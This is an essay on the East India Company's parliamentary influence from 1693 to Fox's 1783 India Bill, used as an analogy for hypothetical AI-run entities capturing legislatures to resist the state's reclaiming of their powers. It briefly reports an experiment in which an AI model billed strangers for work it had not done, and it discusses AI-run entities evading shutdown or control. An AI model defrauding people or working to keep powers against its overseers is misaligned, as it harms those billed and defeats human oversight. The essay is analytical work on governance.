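# The East India Company's Influence in Parliament and the Capture of Legislatures by AI-Run Entities

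## The Company, Parliament and the meaning of legislative capture

The East India Company was a London trading company that ruled much of India by the early nineteenth century. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with the East. In the seventeenth century it made its money from trading posts on the Indian coast, at Surat, Bombay, Madras and Calcutta. Victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764 then gave it control of the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that Parliament had to settle its relationship with a private firm that had become a territorial power. By the later 1760s the Company collected taxes, judged cases and made war in India, and its stockholders still expected a dividend.

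Parliament could take back the Company's powers, or put ministers over them, whenever it could agree to do so. But some of the members who had to agree owed their money or careers to the Company. There is now a similar worry about organisations that AI systems might one day run. Such an organisation could gain allies in a legislature and use them to keep powers that the state wanted back. The danger in both cases is called legislative capture. The term needs a tight definition, because almost any defeat of a reform looks like capture to its supporters.

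The Company first lost some of its independence through debt. A financial crisis in 1772 left it needing a government loan, and Parliament lent the money in 1773. In return, the Company acknowledged the state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, and a governor-general with a council of four took charge there. The Company kept political control, though now more or less as a tenant of the state. In 1784 William Pitt's India Act set up the Board of Control, six government appointees who supervised the Company's rule.

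### The Company's two courts

Two bodies ran the Company from its house in Leadenhall Street. The Court of Proprietors was the meeting of the stockholders, and it elected the 24 members of the Court of Directors. According to *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), a holder of £500 of stock in this period could vote on a show of hands. Ballots settled all the important questions, and in a ballot £1,000 of stock carried one vote, £3,000 two, £6,000 three and £10,000 four, the maximum. Each vote therefore required £1,000 of stock at the bottom of the scale and £2,500 at the top, so a rich man did better to split £10,000 of stock among ten friends, who could cast ten votes for him. There were 2,163 Proprietors in 1800, and rarely more than 60 people held the full four votes.

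Until 1784 the Proprietors could reverse the Directors' decisions. Pitt's Act ended that power over any proposal the Board of Control had approved, which left the Directors much stronger than the Proprietors. The Directors were also hard to remove. Under a rule of 1773, six of the 24 stood down each year and could return twelve months later, and the Directors in office issued a "House List" recommending the six who were due back. Philips found only three attempts to defeat the list between 1784 and 1834, all of which failed. In practice thirty men rotated through the 24 seats for life, and an outsider had to wait for one of them to die or lose his qualification.

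Candidates canvassed for years to become Directors, largely for the patronage, which was the right to fill paid posts. A Director could give these posts in return for support. In an average year between 1793 and 1812, the Directors appointed about 40 writers (the Company's name for its civil servants), 240 army cadets and 30 assistant surgeons. The chief post at Canton was rumoured to be worth £20,000 a year. Sweny Toone, a retired Bengal officer who won a seat in 1798, opened his first letter after the election by saying that he would have no patronage until January. A member of Parliament with a younger son to place had an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the Directors, even if no money changed hands.

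The East India interest consisted of Members of Parliament with ties to the Company by service, office, trade or family. It contained two groups and was never a single party. The Indian interest was made up of men who had made fortunes in India, whom contemporaries called nabobs, and their relatives. The City and Shipping interest was made up of directors, shipowners, bankers and merchants whose ties to the Company were in London. The same two groups competed inside the Company. Philips describes the City and Shipping men there as strong and well organised, and the Indian interest as large but unorganised.

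### Parliament before reform

The House of Commons had 558 members until 1801, when union with Ireland raised the number to 658. *Mapping the State*, a history of the electoral map around the Reform Act of 1832, counts 389 constituencies by the end of the period. In the English counties, anyone who owned a freehold worth forty shillings qualified to vote. The English boroughs returned 402 members, and each had its own franchise and boundaries, mostly from old royal charters. Some, known as pocket boroughs, had so few voters that a patron controlled the seat and could give it to a friend or sell it. A man back from Bengal with money and no local connections could buy such a seat, although the East India members were always a minority of the House.

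A bill also had to pass the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, and then receive the king's assent. Each of these was a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a law, so an interest that opposed a bill needed to win over only one of them. The king also chose the ministers. They could not govern for long without a majority in the Commons, but a minister who had the king's confidence could use the Crown's offices and favours to build one.

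Contemporaries defended all this by arguing that the Commons ought to contain a balance of the nation's interests, and that the muddle of constituencies produced one. Robert Inglis, the member for Oxford University, listed these interests in March 1831, and included the East Indies along with the West Indies, the landed interest and the national debt. They could therefore see an East India member who spoke up for the Company as doing his job. *Mapping the State* cites the historian Paul Langford's finding that even among borough members who had bought their seats, most still generally attended to their constituencies. The defence was weaker for places overseas. It rested on the idea that members spoke for the whole nation, including towns that elected nobody, and this was plausible only where some members had real links to the people concerned. The American colonists had already complained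 that members lacked such links to them. Members with links to India had mostly made money there, and the people whom the Company taxed had no vote.

### What counts as capture

The modern idea of capture comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the fact that only the state has the power to coerce. An industry can ask the state for a cash subsidy, a bar on new rivals, help against substitute products or fixed prices. A subsidy is usually a poor choice because new firms enter the industry to share it. A bar on rivals prevents this, and the Company's charter gave it one. Voters put up with these favours because studying and voting on every one would take each of them far too much time and effort.

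Stigler illustrated his theory with truck regulation. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which competed with the railways. He found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the railways hauled freight over longer distances and so trucks threatened them less, and where the roads were better. The pattern fits his theory, but it is a correlation across states, and the three factors account for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones.

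Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó's (2006) survey of the research, defines the term broadly as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly ends up manipulating the agency that should control it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes both senses and applies the idea to legislatures as well as agencies.

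Neither sense quite fits Parliament and the Company, because the broad one includes every successful petition and the narrow one excludes lawmakers. Legislative capture therefore needs its own definition. A legislature is captured when an interest that it should govern shapes its decisions against what it would otherwise decide for the public. Using the legislature's own likely decision as the standard avoids having to work out what the public interest really was in 1783. The standard is imperfect, since a legislature free of all pressure can still be ignorant or wrong.

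Capture can happen without bribery, which is the exchange of money or a favour for a vote. A member whose fortune depends on the Company needs no bribe to vote in its interest. Dal Bó's survey covers other means of influence, such as pressure, the supply of information and the movement of people between government and industry. A briber who pays members to block a bill that passes anyway has committed a crime but has not captured the legislature.

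Ordinary representation is harder to separate from capture. Members for a port speak for shipping, and the House learns something from them. The Company's friends sat openly and knew more about India than most of their colleagues. If their arguments convinced members who had nothing to gain, the House agreed with them on the merits, even if the result suited the Company. Pitt's Act, for example, left most Indian patronage with the Directors, who must have welcomed it. But Pitt's public reason was that he wanted the Crown to guide Indian policy "with as little means of corrupt influence as possible". If ministers had controlled hundreds of Indian posts a year, they could have used them to buy support in the Commons, and a member who owned no India stock could vote against that on principle.

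Showing that the Company benefited from a law, or had a motive to influence it, does little to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, criticise most research on the subject for relying on such evidence. Stigler had told scholars to deduce the purpose of a law from its effects, but Carpenter and Moss answer that an industry can gain by accident, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. To show capture, they require an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, a shift of policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry strong enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift. One of their examples is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever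 since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it. Boasts and accusations about East India votes need the same care.

A test for legislative capture can require that the interest had a stake in the decision, that it had a channel to the lawmakers, and that the outcome differed from what would have happened without its influence. The first two are easy to show for the Company. A claim of capture is most likely to fail on the third, and division lists, which record how each member voted, are only a start. Suppose a bill falls by 90 votes, and 40 of its opponents have ties to the interest. The bill would still have fallen by 50 votes if all 40 had stayed away, and by 10 if they had all voted for it, so their own votes did not decide the outcome. They may still have swayed other members or deterred a minister from proposing a stronger bill, but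 showing that requires further evidence.

Unlike Carpenter and Moss's standard, this test does not require proof of intent. That matters for AI systems because it is far from clear what would count as intent in software. The test keeps their point that capture comes in degrees. They call capture weak when the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong when the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new scheme. By the same reasoning, an interest that delays a reform by some years has captured the legislature less than one that defeats the reform.

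### AI-run entities, AI companies and reclamation

An AI-run entity is a legal organisation, such as a company, in which AI systems rather than people make the main decisions. An AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a firm run by people that builds or sells AI systems. When an AI company lobbies a legislature, people choose the aims and answer for the methods, so its success is weak evidence about what an AI-run entity could do.

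No AI system is yet a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so an AI-run entity would need to use an existing legal form, and lawyers disagree about which forms would work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the name "A-corp" for a legal entity through which AI agents would act. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes an operating company run day to day by an AI system, under a holding company that is controlled by a human and can veto the operating company's decisions or shut it down. The operating company is AI-run in practice if that person hardly ever steps in, but not if she overrules the system every week, so the category has no sharp boundary.

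In reclamation, a state takes back powers that a private body holds. Parliament took back some of the Company's powers in 1773 and more in 1784. Against an AI company, the state would use familiar methods. It would cancel a contract or licence, or take over a service, and send its orders to directors whom a court can fine or imprison. An AI-run entity might have no such person. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that nobody can put an AI system in jail. The state would have to find an owner with the power to switch the system off, as in the holding-company model, or freeze the entity's accounts, dissolve it, or cut off the computers it runs on. If officials lacked the legal authority for any of this, they would have to ask the legislature for it, and a captured legislature could refuse.

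All this assumes an AI-run entity that has something worth taking back. As of early December 2026, none with real economic weight is on record. The closest examples may be the three small businesses that the firm Skyfall AI bought and handed to its system Steve-001. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue at one of them grew by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase.

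Experiments in which AI models started businesses from scratch have gone worse. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each founded five real businesses, with $1,000 of capital per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money, and that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer for 72 hours and earned nothing, though one of them billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Three days is too short to judge a business, and these models are improving quickly. But in all three cases people provided the money, and the sums in the two experiments would not have bought one vote in a ballot at East India House, where a vote required £1,000 of stock in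 the money of the 1780s.

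## How East India money became seats in Parliament

In the early 1690s the Company tried to buy political support with cash. It had forfeited its charter, and a group of interlopers, merchants who traded with the East without its licence, were promoting a rival company. The Company wanted a new charter from William III, which he could grant on the advice of a few ministers. It also wanted an Act of Parliament to confirm the charter, and for that it needed a majority in both Houses.

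### The bribes of 1693

The House of Commons journal for 12 March 1695 records a committee's report on the Company's books, including what the Company had spent each year on "special service". It spent £1,284 in 1688 and £80,468 in 1693, the latter being three quarters of the total since 1688. Most of the money left the treasury on the word of the governor, Sir Thomas Cooke. He told his colleagues how much he had spent but not who had received it, and several of them said that the Company had always disclosed the details before his time.

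Cooke was a member of the House of Commons, which was investigating him. The biographical article *Sir Thomas Cooke* dates his election for Colchester to November 1694. Parliament passed an Act that protected him from lawsuits if he revealed where the money had gone. On 23 April 1695 he swore to an account of £67,031, which the House entered in its journal the next day.

Of this, £40,000 had gone to Sir Basil Firebrace, a merchant who had lost money in the interloping trade. Cooke described £10,000 of it as compensation for those losses. The other £30,000 came from contracts in which the Company promised to buy £60,000 of its own stock from Firebrace at 150% of face value if the charter passed. By the time it did, the stock was trading at 100%, so the Company owed him the difference of £30,000. A further contract, for £40,000 of stock, depended on an Act of Parliament within 18 months. No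 Act passed, so the contract became void.

Much less of the money was meant for the Commons. Cooke gave £10,000 to Richard Acton, who said he had friends who would speak to members. He gave Acton another £2,000 for interest and for his trouble. When a committee of both Houses questioned Acton, he said he had given the money to people with influence over members, and that the only member he had paid himself was a Mr Goldwell, who was dead. James Craggs, who had received £4,540 of the money, denied paying any member. The Commons published this evidence in its journal for 27 April. A merchant named Molyneux took £338 that he said was for Lord Colchester, then a member of the Commons, and later admitted to Cooke that he had kept it. Cooke said he "found no good fruit" from the money spent on the House.

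The Company did better with the men around the king. Firebrace promised 5,500 guineas to Charles Bates, a friend of the Duke of Leeds, the president of the Privy Council. Bates signed a receipt for 3,000 of them that bound him to return the money if the charter had not passed by the following 25 March. Firebrace testified that once Bates had the notes, the Company's men had free access to the duke and found him willing to help. Bates swore that all the money was for himself, though he had handed 4,400 guineas back to Firebrace in the week of the inquiry. Cooke and Sir Josiah Child, another Company leader, had also set aside £50,000 for the king if he would agree to an Act, but heard that he would not meddle in the matter.

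The Commons impeached Leeds on 27 April. Both Houses declared Cooke's account unsatisfactory, and two days later the Commons learned that the Lords had passed a bill to imprison Cooke, Firebrace and others. According to the biographical article *Thomas Osborne, 1st Duke of Leeds*, the case against the duke collapsed when his servant, the supposed go-between, fled the country. Leeds had been open about his view that bribery was a universal custom in public business.

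The Company got its charter in 1693 but never got the Act it wanted, and in 1698 Parliament set up a rival company. The bribes may have helped it get the charter, although Leeds had publicly called the forfeiture a hardship and might have helped without a bribe. In the Commons the money seems to have been wasted, partly because the Company had to work through brokers, who would not say whom they had paid and had a strong incentive to pay nobody. When Cooke asked Firebrace where the £30,000 had gone, Firebrace replied that it was his own money and that Cooke had no right to ask.

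A man with his own seat in the House did not need a broker. In 1701 the Commons expelled an East India director for corruption in four constituencies. *Electoral Corruption in the Long Eighteenth Century*, from the ECPPEC research project on elections of the period, cites Daniel Defoe's warning at that time against "Stock-Jobbing Elections". The fear that East India money would buy seats was therefore more than half a century old when the first large fortunes from Bengal reached Britain.

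### The price of a seat

Philips gives reasons why returned nabobs wanted to be in Parliament. They had held great power in India and disliked obscurity in England. Seats were easy to buy, and a man who wanted a baronetcy had a better chance of one if he sat in the Commons or the Court of Directors. Thirteen nabobs were MPs in November 1774, and 18 in November 1783.

The best-known quotation on the price of a seat comes from Lord Chesterfield, who offered a dealer £2,500 for a safe one for his son in 1767. The dealer laughed and said that rich men from the East and West Indies had taken every borough for at least £3,000 each, and two or three for £5,000. This is weak evidence that nabobs alone had pushed up the price, because West Indians were also bidding and the dealer had an interest in saying that seats were scarce. It does show that by 1767 people in the trade expected nabobs to be among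 the buyers.

The general election of 1784 gives a better measure. John Robinson, who managed elections for the government, advised William Pitt that some 72 seats could be had "for money". Philips found that East India members were returned for 20 of them. That was 28% of the seats on Robinson's list, though East India members made up only about 11% of the House that year. A third of all East India members sat for a seat on the list. This fits the usual picture of men with money and few local roots, but it does not prove that all 20 paid, since a patron could give a seat to a friend or relative.

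Francis Sykes, for example, turned an Indian fortune into a seat. In the later 1760s he was the Company's resident at the Nawab's court at Murshidabad in Bengal, a post that gave him a role in managing the revenue and plenty of opportunity for private trade. He came home rich, and in 1771 he bought the Basildon estate in Berkshire and entered the Commons for Shaftesbury, a small borough in Dorset. He stood there again at the general election of 1774 with Thomas Rumbold, who had also made his money in the Company's service.

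This time Sykes and Rumbold had an opponent, Hans Winthrop Mortimer, and their agents paid for votes. A man dressed as Punch, the puppet, sat behind a door and passed packets of twenty guineas to the voters through a hole in it, so that nobody could swear to who had paid them. A 1775 print mocked the trick. A Commons committee threw out both men and gave Mortimer a seat. He then sued Sykes for bribery and won £11,000.

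Something similar had happened at Hindon, in Wiltshire. Richard Smith, a general who had commanded the Company's army in Bengal, won a seat there in 1774. Investigators found that householders had received up to 20 guineas each during the campaign, and according to ECPPEC hardly anyone had tried to hide it. The Commons ordered the attorney general to prosecute Smith and his fellow member, Thomas Brand Hollis, who had no Indian fortune. A special jury tried them at Salisbury in March 1776, and Gurney's *The trials on the informations* (1776) records the proceedings from his shorthand notes. The court later fined each of them 1,000 marks, about £667, and sent them to prison for six months.

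Six months in prison was more than most corrupt candidates of the time had to fear, but these punishments did not end anyone's career. Philips's lists of members show Smith back in the Commons after the election of 1780 and sitting for Wareham in the 1790s. Sykes won Shaftesbury again in 1780 and moved to Wallingford in 1784. Rumbold governed Madras, returned, and sat for Yarmouth on the Isle of Wight from 1781.

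For a newly rich man, bribing voters one at a time was also worse value than buying a seat from the owner of a pocket borough. Twenty guineas is £21, so 200 voters at the top rate would cost £4,200, about what Chesterfield's dealer was asking for a safe seat. A candidate who bribed voters still had to win the poll, and could then lose the seat on a petition. Paying a patron avoided both problems, because the law punished the bribery of voters but did not forbid patrons to sell seats until 1809.

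### Indian posts and India stock

The Company's directors could offer patronage as well as cash. Each could expect to fill at least six or seven posts in an ordinary year, or at least 42 over a full seven-year Parliament. Philips names Charles Grant and David Scott among the directors who used part of their patronage to keep their seats in Parliament. Scott sat for Forfarshire and then for St Andrews, and Scottish constituencies had so few voters that a handful of appointments could affect an election.

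A Commons committee in 1809 valued a writership at £3,500 and a cadetship at between £150 and £500, so one place in the civil service was worth roughly as much as a seat had been in Chesterfield's day. A director who gave such a place to the son of a borough patron could repay a large debt without spending his own money. The law forbade him to sell the appointment, but he ran little risk in giving it away because hardly anyone could prove what he had expected in return. The directors investigated sales of patronage in 1790 and 1799, and each time one of them had to resign. The 1809 committee cleared the directors but found that some people had sold appointments the directors had given them.

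Philips thought the directors generally distributed their patronage honestly and well. He may be right, but a sound appointment could also be a political favour, for example if a director gave a cadetship to a capable young man whose uncle controlled a borough. Of the 110 men who served as directors between 1784 and 1833, 45 sat in Parliament at some point. Some were bankers and shipowners who could have bought a seat anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how many sat there because of the patronage.

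Members of Parliament could also buy India stock. Between 60 and 100 of them usually owned some, which gave them a financial interest in the Company and, if they owned enough, a vote for its directors. Candidates for director needed these votes and often rewarded supporters with appointments, so a member with enough stock could use his vote to bargain for a relative's post.

For most members who held Company stock, the financial interest was probably small. An Act of 1793 allowed a dividend of 10.5%, so £1,000 of stock paid £105 a year, and policy in India could not easily raise that. They had more to fear for their capital. In January 1831, £1,000 of stock sold for about £2,200, and a law that ended the Company's trade without compensation would have cost them much of that. Stock therefore gave members a reason to oppose measures that would ruin the Company, but much less reason to oppose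 closer supervision, as long as the dividend was safe.

### How many members there were

Philips listed every member of each Parliament from 1780 to 1834 whom he could tie to the Company. The House was larger after 1801, so his totals need to be converted into percentages of seats before they can be compared over time.

| Date | East India members | Size of the House | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1783 | 58 | 558 | 10.4% |
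| July 1784 | 60 | 558 | 10.8% |
| August 1802 | 95 | 658 | 14.4% |
| October 1806 | 103 | 658 | 15.7% |
| Election of 1830 | 62 | 658 | 9.4% |
| By 1834 | 45 | 658 | 6.8% |

From 1784 to 1806 the number of East India members rose by 72%, but their share of the House rose by only 46% because the House also grew. Even at the peak, more than five in six members had none of the East India ties that Philips counted.

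He defined the Indian interest broadly, counting the Company's own servants, officers who had served the king in the East, and relatives of people with Indian connections. Of the members he listed for November 1783, he assigned 31 to the Indian interest and the other 27 to the City and Shipping interest. About a dozen of the 31, including William Pulteney, who sat for Shrewsbury, qualified only through a relative's Indian connection. How much a cousin's fortune in Bengal affected a member's vote must have varied a great deal from family to family.

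But Philips left out members whose only link with the Company was India stock. He says there were seldom fewer than 60 or more than 100 of them. Adding them to the 60 members of 1784 would give a total of 120 to 160, or 22% to 29% of the House. This may be too high, because elsewhere in the book he gives the same range for all members who held stock, some of whom were already on his lists. He also left out a few doubtful cases, such as a George Ross who may or may not have been the George Ross once posted as a writer at Fort Marlborough. There were seven such cases for the Parliament elected in 1784.

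The Company's strength in 1783 can therefore be put at 18 members by counting only the nabobs, at 58 by following Philips, or at well over 100 by adding the stockholders. The figure of 58 is the most useful for the question of capture because it covers the people whose careers or family money depended on the Company, though it does not show how they voted. According to Philips, East India members seldom worked together except when Indian affairs were before the House, and in 1783 they divided even on Fox's India Bill. He still thought that the independence of the Court of Directors rose and fell with the number of East India members.

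### The Spectator's table of 1831

One contemporary count can be compared with Philips's. The Spectator's *Parliamentary Influence of the East India Company* appeared in January 1831, during the national debate over parliamentary reform, and drew on notes from an unnamed correspondent. It counted ten directors in the Commons and 51 "proprietors and others". The total of 61 is close to Philips's 62 for the election of 1830, but the agreement is partly luck, because the Spectator included stockholders, whom Philips left out, and apparently did not count relatives such as cousins. It identified only 18 members who had served the Company in India, six of whom drew Company pensions of between £1,000 and £2,000 a year.

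The table also shows that three of the directors' constituencies were proprietary boroughs, meaning boroughs with an owner, and that another four had 850 voters in total. Of the other 51 members, 28 sat for proprietary boroughs, the kind of seat that reformers wanted to abolish. The members who were most useful to the Company were therefore unusually vulnerable to a change in the electoral map.

The Spectator put the patronage of the ten directors at £250,000 a year or more. It valued one writership in China at £10,000, 68 in India at £5,000 each, and 460 military, medical and clerical posts at £500 each. These total £580,000, of which ten of the 24 directors would have had about £242,000 if all had equal shares. Philips estimated that an ordinary director could have sold his patronage for only £5,000 to £6,000 a year, or £50,000 to £60,000 for ten directors. The estimates differ partly because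 the number of posts had grown by the 1820s and partly because the Spectator used higher prices. It valued a writership at almost 50% more than the 1809 committee had, and every lesser post at the top of the committee's range for a cadetship. On either estimate, the patronage was worth many times the directors' salaries of £300 a year.

Members with India stock held 100 votes at East India House. The Spectator valued these votes at £2,200 each, or £220,000 in all. That total is a minimum, because a member with several votes had to own more than £1,000 of stock for each. The table also covers the Lords, where 17 peers with Company connections, including the Duke of Wellington, had 31 votes.

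The Spectator warned its readers against taking the table as a prediction of votes. It argued that a member's tie to the Company was one bias among several, and that many of these men had just as much at stake in opposing interests. The table showed only how large a group could form if nothing else divided it. The Spectator added that other members owed their seats to the Company's influence and, "it is said", to its funds, but it named none of them.

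It also reported how the Company's directors voted on a question that had nothing to do with India. In November 1830 Sir Henry Parnell moved to send the king's civil list, which paid for the royal household and some officials, to a committee. One director voted for the motion and seven voted with the government against it. The motion passed and brought down Wellington's government. The directors may have sided with the ministers because the Company dealt with the government every week and they had little to gain by offending it.

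### Ministers in Leadenhall Street

Ministers had been trying to influence the Company for as long as its friends had been trying to influence Parliament. By buying voting stock, a minister could gain a say in who ran Bengal. Under Lord North, prime minister from 1770 to 1782, John Robinson organised a party of government supporters in the Court of Proprietors. One of them, a man named Maclean, bought India stock on the ministry's behalf under Robinson's guidance.

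In 1784 Charles James Fox and Pitt fought for control of the Company's Direction. Fox's bill to place the Company under seven commissioners had just failed, and three places in the Direction were empty. In January Richard Atkinson, a rum contractor who acted for Pitt's side, and the veteran director Laurence Sulivan filled all three with Pitt's supporters, including Atkinson himself. In April Fox's friends put up six candidates of their own and printed a false House List in the newspapers to help them, but all six lost. Sulivan then stood for the chairmanship and lost by one vote, after Pitt, who distrusted him, forbade Atkinson to support him.

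Atkinson wanted a law that let ministers appoint the chairman every year and gave the directors their places for life, on the theory that whoever controlled the chairman controlled the Court. Pitt refused because he did not want to seem to be after the Company's patronage. But the ministry eventually got a share of that patronage. While Henry Dundas ran the Board of Control, the directors began, as a courtesy, to let the Board fill as many posts as their chairman did, about one fourteenth of the total.

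Dundas was the most successful of the managers. From 1788 to 1800 he used the government's influence among the Proprietors to settle one election after another, and people said that he kept a waiting list of candidates. With Dundas's support, Charles Grant needed to canvass for only two months in 1794, the shortest canvass on record. In 1798 Sweny Toone counted Dundas, the Treasury, 21 directors and much of the shipping interest among his supporters. Philips concludes that Dundas was the only President of the Board to manage the Company in this way with any success, and that even he did so only for a time.

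All this makes it harder to say who was influencing whom. When a director who owed his place to Dundas voted with the government in the Commons, his vote showed the minister's hold over the Company at least as much as the Company's hold over Parliament. Ministers could also make enemies by refusing to help. Dundas refused George Tierney's request for support in 1788, and Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, refused Joseph Hume's in 1813. Both men went into the Commons instead, where they made trouble for Tory governments for years.

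## How Fox's India Bill was defeated in 1783

On 18 November 1783 Charles James Fox asked the Commons for leave to bring in two bills on India. The lesser one dealt with land and the custom of giving and receiving presents. The other would have taken control of the Company from its directors and stockholders, and within about a month it had brought down the government.

Fox was foreign secretary in a coalition with Lord North, whom he had attacked steadily from 1774 to 1782. The coalition had a large majority in the Commons, and the case for acting on India was strong. Philips calls North's Regulating Act of 1773 an almost complete failure, and two parliamentary committees had reported on the Company's affairs in 1781.

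### Seven commissioners

The main bill named seven commissioners who would run the Company for four years, with nine assistants to manage the trade. According to the article *Fox's Martyrs; The General Election of 1784* (1939), the king in council would choose a successor if a commissioner died or resigned, but the king could not dismiss a commissioner unless one or both Houses of Parliament asked him to.

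The commission could therefore outlast the ministry that had chosen it. If the king dismissed Fox in the spring, Fox's nominees would still control India and the posts that went with it until about the end of 1787. The law required a general election by the autumn of that year, so they would still be in office during it.

Fox announced the names on 3 December. *The Fox-North Coalition (Portland's first ministry)* counts four supporters of Fox, two of North's followers, and North's son among the seven. According to Philips, all sixteen men, including the assistants, were either personal friends of Fox and North or strong supporters of the ministry. But he did not think them ignorant of India, and in an earlier article, *The East India Company "Interest" and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937), he rejected a biographer's jibe that they were better known at Brooks's, a fashionable London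 club, than at the India House.

### Burke's case for the bill

Edmund Burke, who drafted much of the bill, defended it in the Commons in a speech published as *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*. He pointed out that Pitt, who opposed the bill, had himself demanded a complete plan and no half measures. He also complained that the bill's opponents had talked about charters and factions but not about the people of India.

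Those opponents kept appealing to "the chartered rights of men". Burke replied that Magna Carta was a charter to restrain power and destroy monopoly, whereas the Company's charter created power and established a monopoly. He accepted that the Company's rights were legally valid and that it had paid for them more than once. He also granted its claim to seven million pounds of revenue a year, an army of sixty thousand men and authority over thirty million people. But he argued that all political power over other people is a trust, and that whoever holds it must use it for their benefit and answer for how he uses it. The Company had received its trust from Parliament, so it was accountable to Parliament, which could take the power back if the Company abused it. The Company's payments for the charter didn't change this, because Parliament could sell its authority but not its duty to control how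 the buyer used it.

Burke set strict limits on this right of reclamation. He would not break a charter on the theory that merchants were unfit to govern, since he had known merchants as able as statesmen and statesmen who thought like pedlars. The abuse had to be great and habitual, what it affected had to be important, and the body responsible had to be impossible to reform as it stood. Most of the speech describes misgovernment in India to show that the abuse was great.

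Burke argued that the Company was incurable because its servants in India had captured it and now chose the directors who formally appointed them. A stockholder who lived on his dividend would at least want to stop the servants from robbing the Company, but Burke thought such stockholders no longer had any influence. The stock that qualified a man to be a director paid about £160 a year, while a director's son newly arrived in Bengal could sell a single contract for £40,000. People therefore bought stock for the vote, and used the vote to protect men who had made fortunes in India or were still making them.

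Burke was speaking as an advocate, and he had sat on one of the committees whose reports he used, but his best example was on the public record. In 1782 the Commons resolved that the directors had a duty to recall Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and William Hornby, the governor of Bombay. The proprietors met and told the directors to ignore the resolution. The directors held an inquiry anyway, from June to October, and decided to remove both men, though seven directors protested. The proprietors met again and ordered them to rescind the decision. The Company could defy the Commons without any votes there because a resolution of one House was not a law. Burke said that leaving the directors in charge under stricter rules would be like muzzling a wolf and making it the guardian of the sheep. He concluded that only new rulers would work.

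### Charters and patronage

The opponents' legal argument was that if Parliament could set aside the Company's charter, no charter was safe, including those of the Bank of England and the City of London. Burke's reply is unlikely to have reassured the City. He said that if the Bank or the City ever behaved as the Company had, its charter would not protect it either.

The argument about patronage probably did more damage to the bill. Critics feared both that it would increase the Crown's influence and that it would reduce that influence for the benefit of a party. Burke called this a contradiction and pointed out that the Crown made no appointments to offices under the Company, so it had no Indian posts to lose. He also argued that a minister who wanted to reform India could hardly entrust the work to people who opposed the reform, and that the commissioners needed a secure term because nobody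 would begin a long reform that court intrigue could end.

Burke also thought his critics were worrying about the wrong kind of influence. A first appointment in India, he argued, was worth little compared with later protection from an inquiry. A man who came home with half a million pounds and a record of wrongdoing depended on whoever could protect him, and a minister could then draw on his whole fortune at no cost to the Treasury. Under the bill, Burke claimed, nobody could offer such protection in secret, because the commissioners could be censured or removed only through a public proceeding in Parliament.

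This addresses the Crown's influence better than it addresses a party's. Commissioners who were safe from the king would also be safe from the next ministry, and they might give out Indian posts to help the party that had chosen them. Burke answered that the country would always have parties. If one of them gained from the reform of India, he argued, it should be the one that had staked its reputation on it, but this gave Pitt's supporters no reason to be convinced.

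Some on the coalition's own side saw the risk. In a letter to the politician William Eden, printed in *Fox's Martyrs*, Lord Loughborough thought it too hazardous to let the commissioners keep their places during good behaviour, even if everything else in the bill were safe. On 21 November Eden told his brother that the measure "will either knock us down or establish us". He expected at least two thirds of the House to support it.

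### The Company's campaign

Almost all the stockholders opposed the bill, but the directors were divided. One of the oldest, Sir William James, died at about this time, according to rumour, from the shock of reading the bill. Of the other 23, fourteen fought it and nine supported Fox, including the chairman, Sir Henry Fletcher. Feeling against the bill at the India House soon forced Fletcher to resign as chairman and director. Two other directors turned down Fox's offer of places as assistants.

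The proprietors formed a committee to defend the Company and elected as its chair Richard Atkinson, who had just switched his support from the coalition to Pitt. Much of the campaign was aimed at opinion outside Parliament. The Company paid for the wide circulation of a print showing Fox as Samson, carrying off the ruins of the India House. Pitt later rewarded another caricaturist, James Sayer, with three offices, including marshal of the Court of Exchequer. Town corporations sent addresses to the king or instructed their MPs to oppose the bill, and the proprietors voted to thank them.

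The Company also made its case to the Lords through lawyers. The journal of the House of Lords shows that the peers received the directors' petition on 12 December and agreed to hear counsel. On the 15th and 16th, two barristers spoke for the Company and two for the directors. The City of London sent its own petition.

The lawyers called Company officials to show that it was solvent and useful to the state. Its accountant testified that it had paid the government nearly £2.5 million from its Indian revenues. He added that customs receipts had been almost £5 million higher in the fifteen years after the Company acquired the revenues of Bengal than in the fifteen years before. Another official put the cash in the treasury at £609,954. Further questioning revealed that £280,575 of this was the Company's own bonds, which it had taken as payment and meant to reissue. Lord Mansfield, who was presiding,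 interrupted more than once to say that the peers already had the figures.

A bookseller also offered the public some of these arguments in *The speech of Mr. Hardinge*, by one of the directors' barristers, for one shilling and sixpence. Nearly all of this was done openly, and most of it was what any company would do when a bill threatened to take away its powers.

### The canvass and the king's message

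Meanwhile, John Robinson, Atkinson and Charles Jenkinson were counting votes in private. Robinson, North's old manager, had deserted him for Pitt. Atkinson was acting for Pitt and Henry Dundas, and Jenkinson was acting for the king. Jenkinson also had a family tie to Indian money through his marriage to a daughter of the nabob William Watts.

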